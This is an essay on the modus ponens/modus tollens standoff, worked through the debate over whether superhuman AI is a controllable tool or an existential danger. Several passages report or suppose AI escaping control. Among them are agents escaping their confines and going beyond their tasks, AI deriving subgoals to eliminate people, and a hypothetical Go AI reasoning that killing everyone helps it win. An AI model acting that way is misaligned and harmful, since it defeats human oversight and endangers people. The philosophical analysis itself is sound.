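# How to choose between opposed intuitions when each side rejects the other's argument

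## How can one valid argument be used for opposite conclusions?

Two people can agree that one claim follows from another and still reason in opposite directions. One accepts the starting claim and so accepts the conclusion (modus ponens), while the other finds the conclusion unbelievable and so rejects the starting claim (modus tollens). Both inferences are valid, so logic alone can't settle who is right. Arguments about whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous often get stuck here. Philosophers sum up the problem as "one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens," and have proposed siding with whoever is more confident, with the intuition that survives rewording, or with the one that has a tested explanation behind it.

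Julia Robinson, later a mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, ran into the problem as a sick child. At nine she came down with scarlet fever, then rheumatic fever, and had to spend a year in bed, where she wanted a bicycle more than anything in the world. Her father told her she would get one when she got well. "I interpreted this as meaning that I was not going to get well", as Reid has her tell it in *The autobiography of Julia Robinson*. (Constance Reid was her sister. She wrote the "autobiography" in Robinson's voice and read it aloud to her for corrections.)

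Julia Robinson and her father both accepted that if she got well, she would get a bicycle. He was sure she would get well, so he concluded that she would get the bicycle. She seems to have been sure that she wouldn't get one, and so concluded that she would not get well. She doesn't state that premise, but it is hard to see how else she reached her conclusion. The logician Richard Zach connected the story to the saying by printing it, without comment, under the title *One person's modus ponens…* (Zach 2014). Robinson did recover, and she was out bicycling with her sister in 1985 when she asked her sister to write something about her.

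### Validity and the two inferences

An argument is *valid* when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is *sound* when it is valid and its premises are true. Only a sound argument guarantees a true conclusion, but checking the logic tests just for validity.

*Modus ponens* is the valid inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q. *Modus tollens* is the valid inference from "if P then Q" and not-Q to not-P. The conditional "if P then Q" excludes exactly one combination, P true and Q false. That leaves both true, which is where modus ponens ends up, and both false, which is where modus tollens ends up. It also leaves P false and Q true anyway, which neither party is arguing for and which people tend to forget. (Julia might have stayed ill, and a soft-hearted father might still have bought the bicycle.)

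"If P then Q" is equivalent to "if not-Q then not-P", so anyone can turn a modus tollens into a modus ponens by rewriting the conditional in its other form. Jon Williamson makes this point in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens* (2022) and concludes that nothing in the logical form favours either side. He also shows that putting probabilities on the premises doesn't help. If both parties are certain of the conditional, they must give zero probability to P being true and Q false, so Q must be at least as probable as P. Someone 90 percent sure of P must then be at least 90 percent sure of Q, while someone 90 percent sure that Q is false must be at least 90 percent sure that P is false. Both people are consistent, though they disagree about both P and Q.

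Even when mathematicians can prove a conditional, they have to choose whether to accept its conclusion or reject its premise. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on Gwern.net, quotes two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If every polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a rational solution, then x² = 2 has a solution p/q, so p² = 2q². The highest power of 2 that divides p² has an even exponent, and the highest that divides 2q² has an odd one. Because p² and 2q² are equal, these exponents are the same integer, which is therefore both even and odd. If every polynomial equation instead has a solution of some kind, then x² = −1 has a solution, which we can call i, and i is not positive, negative or zero.

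Mathematicians reject the supposition that √2 is rational but keep the supposition that −1 has a square root, although the two derivations look much alike. The reasons lie outside the derivations. No integer can be both even and odd, so the conclusion about √2 is unacceptable. But the rule that every number is positive, negative or zero was known to hold only for real numbers, and nobody had shown that a square root of −1 must be real. That gave mathematicians a good reason to accept the strange conclusion that i is none of the three.

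### Moore's hand

Outside mathematics, people often choose the direction of an argument by *intuition*, meaning that a claim seems true to them before they infer it from anything else. The standard example in philosophy is Moore's *Proof of an External World* (1939). Moore held up one hand and then the other, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and announced that he had just proved that things exist outside the mind. He thought the proof "perfectly rigorous". He said it was no different from proving that a page has three misprints to a man who doubts it, who will give in once somebody points to all three.

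A sceptic about the external world has an argument against him, and it goes roughly like this:

1. If Moore knows that he has a hand, then he knows that he is not merely dreaming it.
2. He does not know that he is not dreaming it.
3. So he does not know that he has a hand.

The reply keeps the first line and turns the rest over. Moore does know that he has a hand, so he knows that he is not dreaming it. Philosophers call this a *Moorean shift*: someone rejects a premise of a valid argument because they find the denial of its conclusion more believable than the premises taken together. (Whether comparing certainties in this way can show anything is a further question.)

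The name is still used, though it fits Moore a little loosely. In the 1939 lecture he argues from the existence of his hands to the existence of external objects, not to his being awake. He says that he has conclusive evidence that he is awake but cannot prove it, and he insists that he can know things he cannot prove. Williamson notes that the Moore scholar Thomas Baldwin disputes the usual reading, on which Moore simply reverses the sceptic's argument.

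The origin of the saying is less clear. It is usually credited to Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science. Larry Wright attributed "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens" to him in the journal *Mind* in 1973, as did the logic treatise *Entailment*, by Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap, in 1975. But nobody seems to have found the line in anything Salmon had published by then. His 1989 book has a similar line about one person's counterexample being another's modus ponens, and the full saying appears in his *Causality and Explanation* in 1998, where he credits no one else. Hilary Putnam was already calling it a "well known maxim" by 1994. Some accounts credit Fred Dretske, but his version dates from 1995, more than twenty years after Wright's article. The best guess is that Salmon said it in lectures or to colleagues, and that other people put it into print first.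 In that case the attribution is right, but the only evidence for it is the two early reports.

### The same argument about AI

The AI dispute fits this pattern once both sides accept one conditional: if AI stays a tool under its makers' control, it is not dangerous in the way feared. The fear is that people will lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, and perhaps go extinct. It doesn't include ordinary accidents or people using AI to hurt each other. We can grant the conditional for now and leave aside whether it is true.

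The argument from the tool claim runs:

1. If AI stays a tool under its makers' control, it is not dangerous in the way feared.
2. AI will stay a tool under its makers' control.
3. So AI is not dangerous in the way feared.

The argument from danger runs:

1. If AI stays a tool under its makers' control, it is not dangerous in the way feared.
2. AI is dangerous in the way feared.
3. So AI will not stay a tool under its makers' control.

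Both are valid. They can't both be sound, since the second premise of each contradicts the conclusion of the other.

The second premise of the danger argument is attractive because of the *danger intuition*, the sense that building agents much more capable than people is dangerous unless special care succeeds. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts it bluntly. "We're creating alien beings", he told the Guardian in a reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him on today's systems: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." Hinton thinks that in pursuing that goal, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", with no bad actor involved. *Godfather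 of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that he expects AI to get harder to control as it gets smarter, and that even he was alarmed by AI agents that had recently escaped their confines and done real damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. They expect loss of control by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

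The opposing intuition is the *tool intuition*, the sense that AI is software that does what people build and use it to do and stays under their control. The philosopher Michael Huemer states it clearly in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, an essay that seems to date from spring 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. Huemer writes that a chatbot turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies and adds many more numbers, and turns the result back into text. He asks the reader to imagine doing this by hand, alone in a room with a book of 175 billion numbers. After about a million years, the reader passes a sheet of figures out through a slot, and the figures encode a fluent answer to a question the reader never understood. Huemer argues that if the arithmetic gives a person no understanding, it gives none to a computer, which is "just a calculating machine."

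Huemer still thinks AI can be dangerous. His example of the harm a calculating machine can do is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber killed in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her six seconds before the crash but did not recognize her as a person, and the car failed to brake. Huemer also worries that a computer error in a weapons system might start a war. But he doubts that AI will exterminate humanity, because that would take a long and complicated plan that could overcome everything people did to stop it. He thinks it very unlikely that a system without desires would carry out all those steps by mistake.

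Hinton and Huemer both give arguments rather than just reporting their intuitions, but their arguments depend on those intuitions. Someone who already sees AI as a calculator will take "alien beings" as a figure of speech, while someone who already sees it as an agent will think it irrelevant that AI works by adding and multiplying.

AI might escape its makers' control and still do no harm. This is roughly Huemer's fallback position, as he thinks that if people ever build a machine with real desires, they will probably give it benevolent ones. So evidence that AI is escaping control counts against the tool premise without proving the danger premise.

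### Countering and invalidating

In a passage from his book *Good and Real*, reproduced in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gary Drescher explains why exchanges like this repeat without settling anything. He compares a paradox to adding up a grid of numbers by rows, then by columns, and getting two different totals. The totals have to match, so there must be an error, but the mismatch doesn't show where it is. Adding up the rows again, however carefully, won't find an error in the columns.

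He separates two things people do when they rebut an argument. To *counter* it is to give another argument for the opposite conclusion. To *invalidate* it is to show that one of its steps doesn't follow or that one of its premises is false. Invalidating an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion but doesn't make the conclusion false, so a firm rebuttal needs both. In a standoff, each side's argument already counters the other's, but nobody has yet invalidated either one.

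In the AI case both arguments are valid in form and share their first premise, so the fault must lie in one of the second premises. Answering the danger argument with "It's only software", or the tool argument with "It's smarter than us", doesn't identify that fault. A reader's comment beneath Huemer's essay comes closer by objecting that he confuses consciousness with agency. The commenter points out that the game-playing program AlphaZero already aims to win, whether or not it experiences anything. If that is right, "it only calculates" no longer supports "it has no goals", and the tool premise has less support. In the other direction, Huemer takes Yudkowsky to hold that a superintelligence would almost inevitably kill people, and he answers that humans are vastly smarter than ants and have not tried to exterminate them. Perhaps the comparison is poor, since people kill many ants when they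 build, but Huemer is at least challenging a specific step in the argument.

A Moorean shift rejects a premise only because it denies the conclusion. It can look like an invalidation, but it offers nothing to a person who doesn't already share that denial. Williamson thinks this is worst for undecided outsiders, who come to philosophers for help with a question and find a reasonable argument on each side, each easy to resist by denying its conclusion. He says they need *public* justification, meaning reasons that are accessible to everyone in the debate and objective enough to favour one side. He doubts that evidence will do, because one party rejects the premise that the other counts as evidence. His doubt is fair about the disputed premise, but less convincing about an observation that both parties would accept.

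When Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light in a prize contest, Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd and took it to refute the theory. François Arago, an ally of Fresnel's, tested the prediction and found the spot. Poisson's modus tollens therefore failed, because it relied on the premise that there was no spot. Arago's result did not prove Fresnel's theory, however, since some other theory might have implied the same spot.

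A *tie-breaker* is a consideration meant to show which of two opposed intuitions is the better guide to the truth. Much like Arago's experiment, it must bear on whether a disputed premise is true, and someone who starts from the opposite intuition must be able to check it without first changing sides. It must also be able to count against whoever proposes it, as the test for the spot could have counted against Fresnel.

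## Do "AI is dangerous" and "software is a tool" really conflict?

Both arguments about AI rest on the premise that if AI stays a tool under its makers' control, it is not dangerous in the way feared. If that premise is false, AI could be both a tool and dangerous, and nobody would have to choose between the two intuitions.

The claim that software is not dangerous if it is a tool under its makers' control is false if "dangerous" covers any kind of harm. A bomb is a tool, and it is dangerous because it works. But the fear here is of losing control, and if "dangerous" means only that, the claim is close to true by definition, because it already assumes that the software stays under its makers' control. Calling the software a tool adds nothing to the argument.

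One gap remains, because the makers of AI are only some of the people it affects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts "permanent human disempowerment" as an existential outcome, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. The term means that humanity permanently loses any real influence over where civilization is heading, perhaps while people stay alive and even prosper. This could happen without a disaster, as people hand over one decision after another and come to depend on the results. Even if each company controlled its own systems throughout, people in general might be unable to take those decisions back. So the conditional holds only if "control" includes people's ability to do so.

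The tool argument has a weak point in the word "tool". The premise "AI will stay a tool" is easiest to believe when the word means something people make to use, but the conditional premise is believable only when it means something that stays under control. Anyone who accepts each premise in its easier sense has an argument that looks valid but isn't, because "tool" changes meaning between the premises.

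### Present systems and future agents

Sometimes the two sides have different machines in mind. Huemer's calculating machine was a chatbot from about 2023, while the intuition that AI is dangerous concerns agents much more capable than people. Someone can consistently think that the software on their laptop is harmless and that such an agent would be dangerous.

The danger intuition also contains an exception: building such agents is dangerous *unless special care succeeds*. Climbing a cliff is dangerous unless the climber uses a rope, but that doesn't mean anyone at the local climbing club will ever fall to the ground. Likewise, a person who expects AI to stay under control may expect developers to take enough care. The two sides disagree only if one thinks ordinary care is enough and the other doesn't.

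### Tools that only advise

People call a thing a tool because it serves a purpose, or because it does nothing on its own. A hammer is a tool in both senses, while a sheepdog is one only in the first, since a farmer keeps it for herding but the dog decides which way to run.

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed making AI safer by building it as software that doesn't act on its own. He made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment of the organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He described such programs as having two steps. First, the program calculates which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a set of data D. Then a *tool*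 summarizes the calculation for the user, while an *agent* carries out A. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, so he expected they could do the same with an AI far smarter than people. A person would then read the AI's advice and decide what to do.

Karnofsky was much more pessimistic about agents. He imagined a team that builds an extremely powerful agent, gives it goals meant to be safe, and has 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the reasoning. He still put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction above 90 percent. He could consistently hold something like both intuitions because he applied them to different designs.

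Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His answer is a fair point about which charity to fund, but it gives no reason to think that developers will stick to tools.

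Gwern, the pseudonymous writer behind Gwern.net, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs won't stay tools. Part of the argument is that waiting for human approval is slow, which puts tools at an economic disadvantage. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed. People also stop adding much. In chess tournaments where humans played with computer help, the humans at first improved the play, but from about 2007 their mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

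The rest of the argument is that a system that chooses what to try next can learn more than one given a fixed set of data. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves in human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only giving advice, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

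The learning argument is a weaker reason than it looks for letting AI act in the world. AlphaGo experimented on a simulated board, and its owners could still have used it only to suggest moves afterward. The economic argument is harder to rebut. Gwern allows that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, and lists a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win out economically anyway. A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, points out that the best plan a tool can find will make good use of the owner's resources, and that the AI itself is one of the most useful.

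So far developers have done much as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI promoting agents in 2025 because users wanted them and investors were excited about them. By then METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had measured exponential growth in the length of the tasks they could complete, and the supplement points out that longer tasks demand more initiative from the AI. By late 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

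AI agents carry out actions, so they are not tools in Karnofsky's sense, which covers only software that gives advice. They are still tools in the sense that a sheepdog is, since people build them for a purpose and give them tasks, though there are recorded cases of agents going beyond those tasks. Anyone who expects AI to stay under control can therefore no longer argue that software only gives advice, and needs a different reason.

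### Harm in use and loss of control

The self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg was dangerous, though nobody thinks it had escaped Uber's control. Sienicki and Sienicki separate this general kind of harm from what they call autonomous misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend and they fail to contain it. Misuse needs very little autonomy and may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. An autonomous catastrophe needs a capable system that can act for itself, has access to the outside world and keeps going when people try to stop it.

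They also argue that evidence for one step of a pathway to catastrophe does not necessarily support the other steps. A fatal crash or a fraud committed with a chatbot is a good reason to say "AI is dangerous", but it gives little reason to expect AI to escape control. The tool side can benefit from the same confusion. Showing that AI bears people no ill will does not show that it is safe, because a system can do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective without any hostility.

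### Sharks, ducks and software

"AI is dangerous" and "software is a tool" are *generics*, general statements that don't indicate how many members of a kind have a given property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that "all" or "most" can answer the question "How many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" cannot.

The share of a group that has a property doesn't predict whether people accept a generic statement about the group. People accept "ducks lay eggs", which is true of only about half of ducks, but reject "ducks are female", even though every duck that lays eggs is female. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which is true of fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes, but reject "bees are sterile", which is true of more than 90 percent.

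The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains the mosquito example by the kind of property involved. When a property is striking, especially if it is dangerous, people generalize from very few cases. That is why they accept "sharks attack bathers", though hardly any sharks ever do. But Leslie thinks a few attacks don't make the sentence true unless the other sharks would typically attack too, given the chance.

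"Software is a tool" is a generic statement like "tigers are striped", which stays true even though some tigers have no stripes. "AI is dangerous" is also generic, so both can be true, much as "dogs bite" and "dogs are pets" can. But the fact that software usually stays under control offers little reassurance if a single system that escaped control could do permanent damage. And on Leslie's account, a handful of alarming incidents makes "AI is dangerous" true only if the well-behaved systems would typically do the same when circumstances allowed.

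### Two senses of "intelligence"

The danger side has been accused of trading on an ambiguous word as well. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

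The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second premise the *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first, it means *general intelligence*, a range of abilities like a human's but greater. In the second, it means *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding the means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligence presumably could too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful, because a chess program deals only with its board, however well it plays. Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved AlphaGo. According to those who fear such systems, it could work out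 that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume that it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

In effect, they are asking whether one machine can combine an agent's wide view of the world with a tool's fixed purpose. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that it can. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means games won, it would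 judge the thought to be false, and greater intelligence makes people and machines less likely to accept falsehoods. (His comparison is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.)

Reflection usually wouldn't change the machine's goal either, because the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would switch to preserving ecosystems only if that would produce more paperclips, which it normally wouldn't. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI offers the paperclip AI 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find otherwise.

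More seriously, he concedes that his defence mostly fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels it to act on them. He admits that it is a little circular to rule this out by assuming that an AI can have a stable final goal. But he doubts that all three claims are true, and even if they were, morality might not favour human survival, a possibility that Müller and Cannon also allow.

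Häggström has the stronger argument. AI is a risk if there is a real possibility that a very capable system will have a harmful goal and keep it. Müller and Cannon show only that such a system might give up the goal after reflecting on it, not that it would. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they end by saying that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating. However, both papers are about machines with one clear final goal, and neither shows that the systems developers build will have one.

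### Where podcast guests part ways

If the dispute over existential risk were mainly verbal, people who argue about it at length should disagree about definitions, or not disagree at all. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in Lex Fridman podcast interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used two language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third to compare the two versions and decide the final one. The models labelled each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.

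The interviews yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and assessed whether one person could hold both. They classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible, compared with 37 percent of pairs about AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent of pairs about its effect on human relationships. So opponents on existential risk contradict each other far more often than opponents in the other two debates, though almost a fifth of the pairs on existential risk were compatible.

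The models then looked for the "root" disagreements in each conflicting pair, meaning those that would not disappear if the speakers settled some other disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared the roots with the premises that the speakers had used:

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
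| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

By subtraction, definitions account for only about 4 percent of the roots of disagreement. The speakers cited many facts, but they disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen.

One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AIs could contain the ones that go wrong. They also disagree about whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a failure that allows no second chance. This last disagreement counts as factual, but it too is largely about the future.

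Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. This is evidence that the extraction was accurate, but not that the disagreements were later sorted into the right types. The models also had to fill in at least one unstated premise for about three quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection, and a shift between two meanings of "tool" might well be misclassified as a causal disagreement. The guests of one podcast are also not a representative sample of everyone who argues about AI. Even so, 4 percent is low enough that the dispute is unlikely to be purely verbal.

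Koçak and colleagues sum up the existential-risk debate as "Design versus Emergence". One side sees AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, and the other sees it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. This summary is their own interpretation of the catalogue of arguments, but it is close to what separates the tool intuition from the danger intuition.

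### The conflict that remains

Two people can also agree on the size of the risk and still sound like an optimist and a pessimist. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe can truthfully say both that AI will probably stay under control and that it is dangerous, just as Russian roulette is dangerous even though a person who plays one round will probably survive. Häggström puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 percent.

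To conflict, then, the two claims must be about the same systems, the same amount of care, the same kind of harm and the same level of risk. Suppose that developers build AI agents much more capable than people at almost everything, under the competition they actually face and with roughly the safety methods they use now. The two sides can then say:

- *The tool claim:* there is less than a 1 percent chance that people will permanently lose the ability to correct or stop those agents.
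- *The danger claim:* the chance is 1 percent or more.

Only one of these claims can be true. The 1 percent line could have been drawn elsewhere, and two people just either side of it would hardly disagree, but Yudkowsky and Soares are far above it and Huemer is presumably below. Neither claim depends on whether people lose the ability because the agents resist or because nobody can manage without the agents any more.

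Both claims could also be true whether or not anyone ever builds such agents. Ten of the podcast guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. They could be right and still accept the danger claim, just as Karnofsky could recommend tools because he expected agents to be dangerous.

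## Should the more confident side win?

When two claims can't both be true, the simplest tie-breaker is to keep the one you are surer of. Moore used it against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that people don't really know, for example, that the object in front of them is a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions in Russell's argument. He did not try to show which one was false, but replied that he was "more certain" that he did know it was a pencil than that "a single one of these four assumptions" was true (quoted in McPherson 2009, *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*).

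The philosopher David Lewis generalized this. He defined a *Moorean fact* as something "that we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument" against it. His example was the fact that we know a lot.

Thomas Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?* (the French translation of a 2005 article), explains why rejecting an argument you can't fault might not be plain stubbornness, even if it can look that way. Suppose you go through an argument carefully and find nothing wrong with it. Either it has no flaw, or you missed one. If the conclusion is incredible enough, it is more likely that you missed one. Kelly points out that this is an oddly modest kind of dogmatism, because it depends on admitting your own limits, whereas the sceptic insists that an argument that looks flawless must be flawless.

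Both sides of the AI dispute can reason this way. Someone who finds it obvious that software stays under control can assume that every argument for disaster contains a mistake, and someone who finds the danger obvious can assume the same about Huemer's argument from arithmetic. If confidence settles the dispute, each will conclude that their own side has won.

### What "more certain" means

Kelly sympathizes with Moore but rejects most versions of his rule. One version is to keep the more *plausible* claim, meaning the one that seems truer at first sight. Rinard gives a good counterexample in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and much less obvious that two sets are the same size whenever you can pair off all their members. But you can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, without leaving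 out a number from either set. So if the pairing principle is right, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Mathematicians keep the principle and give up the claim that seemed obvious.

Another version is to keep the claim you were more *confident* of before you noticed the conflict. Kelly objects that this confidence partly depends on how strong you expect the opposing arguments to be. He was extremely confident that the next American president would be a Democrat or a Republican, partly because he expected any argument to the contrary to be feeble. If someone then produced a strong one, part of his earlier confidence would have been based on a mistake and should no longer count. As a child, Kelly was also certain that the Earth stood still. He was probably surer of that than of some of the things people told him to persuade him otherwise, but he was not irrational to change his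 mind.

Comparing how confident you are after hearing the argument doesn't fix the rule, because you are still trying to work out how confident to be at that point.

Kelly concludes that you should keep whichever belief is more *reasonable*, given all the evidence and arguments you have met. He admits that this is close to trivial. Hinton and Huemer could both accept this rule and still disagree. Moore seems to have seen the difficulty, since he asked "how on earth" anyone was to decide which of two things it was rational to be surer of, though he apparently meant the question rhetorically.

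### Counterexamples and principles

Since the reasonable-belief rule doesn't show that Moore was right, Kelly looks for support in how philosophers work. A sceptic's argument usually depends on a general principle about what knowledge requires. Accepting that principle means giving up an enormous number of judgments about particular cases, such as the judgment that Moore knows he has a hand.

Elsewhere, philosophers give up principles for much weaker reasons. Many used to think that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a few cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, and nearly everyone agreed that these people lack knowledge and that the definition was wrong. Kelly concludes that the sceptic is asking for special treatment by wanting to keep her principle after it has failed the kind of test that normally leads philosophers to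 reject one.

Rinard replies that a great many judgments about cases can be wrong together. Suppose that whenever a fair coin lands heads several times in a row, a gambler thinks tails is more likely on the next toss. He then learns the principle that heads and tails are equally likely on every toss. The principle contradicts dozens of his judgments, but he should keep the principle and drop the judgments.

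Her other example is closer to scepticism. A man who has never studied philosophy thinks he is justified in being *certain* that there is a book on the table and that the sun will rise tomorrow. A philosopher tells him about evil demons who make people see books that aren't there. He can't rule this out, so he should stop thinking he is entitled to certainty about the book or almost anything else. Most philosophers would agree, though they would add that he still knows the book is there. The sceptic thinks we have misapplied the word "know" just as widely. Rinard's examples show that counting the cases on each side can't prove the sceptic wrong, though they don't show that she is right.

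On Kelly's account, to call something a Moorean fact is to adopt a policy of judging every argument against it to be bad, and to predict that no good one will ever be found. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, points out that a sceptic can adopt the same policy about her own principle. This isn't odd, because many philosophers already treat the law of non-contradiction this way. He also quotes the philosopher John Hawthorne's remark that common sense "pushes us in different directions."

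Pickavance still thinks that sceptics will almost never win, because their principles are much less plausible than the claim that we have hands. That seems right about hands, but it means that plausibility alone decides the dispute and the policy contributes nothing.

Falling back on plausibility doesn't help with AI. Many people find it plausible that a machine that only does arithmetic has no aims of its own, and many find it plausible that something that can outthink you can also get around you. If each side declares its starting point a Moorean fact, both will be following Kelly's policy, and neither will learn anything from the other.

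### How science overturns common sense

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that science can overturn common sense, as it did when it showed that the Earth moves. It is not clear why philosophy can't do the same.

Kelly (2008) argues in *Common Sense as Evidence* that the more credible a claim is, the less credible it is that an argument against it is sound. Philosophers can offer only arguments and theories, while scientists can also make predictions. A theory that seems almost certainly false may predict an observation nobody expects. If people then make that observation, the theory becomes much more probable, even for people who disliked it, as happened with Arago's bright spot. Kelly observes that the metaphysician Peter van Inwagen's theory that there are no chairs does not predict a shortage of places to sit, so such a shortage would not confirm it.

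Rinard argues that predictions are never enough on their own. Suppose that Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happen at the same time. Common sense takes this to be simply true. According to special relativity, it is true in some frames of reference and false in others, and no frame is the right one. On a rival theory, called neo-Lorentzian, one frame is the right one, so the recital and the game either are simultaneous or aren't. The two theories make the same predictions about every possible observation, so no experiment can show which is correct.

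Physicists choose special relativity because it is simpler. So the case against common sense depends on the philosophical assumption that simpler theories deserve more belief. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. Rinard reasons that if this assumption is strong enough to defeat common sense, a purely philosophical argument could have premises that are all just as strong.

One objection is that working bridges and laptops give us reason to trust scientists' assumptions, while philosophers' assumptions have no such record. Rinard asks us to imagine the first scientist, who has all the evidence for special relativity but no record of past successes. She would still be justified in choosing the simpler theory.

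Another objection is that relativity overturns only a rather abstract piece of common sense, and that nothing could overturn the belief that I have hands. Rinard describes a world in which doctors can make a cure for cancer from human hands. You agree to donate yours, and the doctors promise to replace them with perfect fakes. When you wake up, your hands look and feel the same as before. You should believe that your real hands are gone, even though everything would look the same if the doctors had lied and never operated.

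Rinard is right that evidence alone is never enough to justify giving up a belief, but in both of her cases it is a large part of the justification. Nobody would have been reasonable to give up absolute simultaneity without the evidence from physics, or to doubt their hands without the evidence from the hospital. So Kelly's point about surprising observations still holds, and it matters for AI because people can observe, at least in part, whether AI agents get out of their makers' control. The two sides of the AI dispute can therefore surprise each other with evidence, unlike the sceptic and Moore.

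### Where Moorean arguments get their force

McPherson asks what makes Moore's argument about his hands persuasive, to see whether the same kind of argument works in ethics. He targets a reply to *error theory*, the view that nothing is really right or wrong. The reply is that torturing innocent children for fun is wrong, so error theory is false.

He agrees that confidence can't be the whole explanation, because a rule of believing whatever you are confident of would justify wishful thinking. But he thinks confidence is indirect evidence. People who handle evidence well tend to be more confident when their evidence is better, so their confidence is a sign of good evidence, though an unreliable one. He compares this to two friends who each work out how to split a restaurant bill and get different answers. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept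 her answer without finding the other's mistake.

McPherson lists five indirect signs of this kind. One is whether a claim is open to a *debunking explanation*, which explains why people believe the claim without requiring it to be true. He tests the list on a bad argument with the same form as Moore's. In that argument, physicists tell a man that the brick in his hand is mostly empty space, and he raps it with his knuckles and concludes that physics must be wrong.

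| Sign | "I have hands" | "There is no empty space in this brick" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Very high | Very high, before physics |
| Agreement among non-philosophers | Almost total | Almost total, before physics |
| What people must give up if it is false | Nearly all their beliefs about the world | A few beliefs about solidity |
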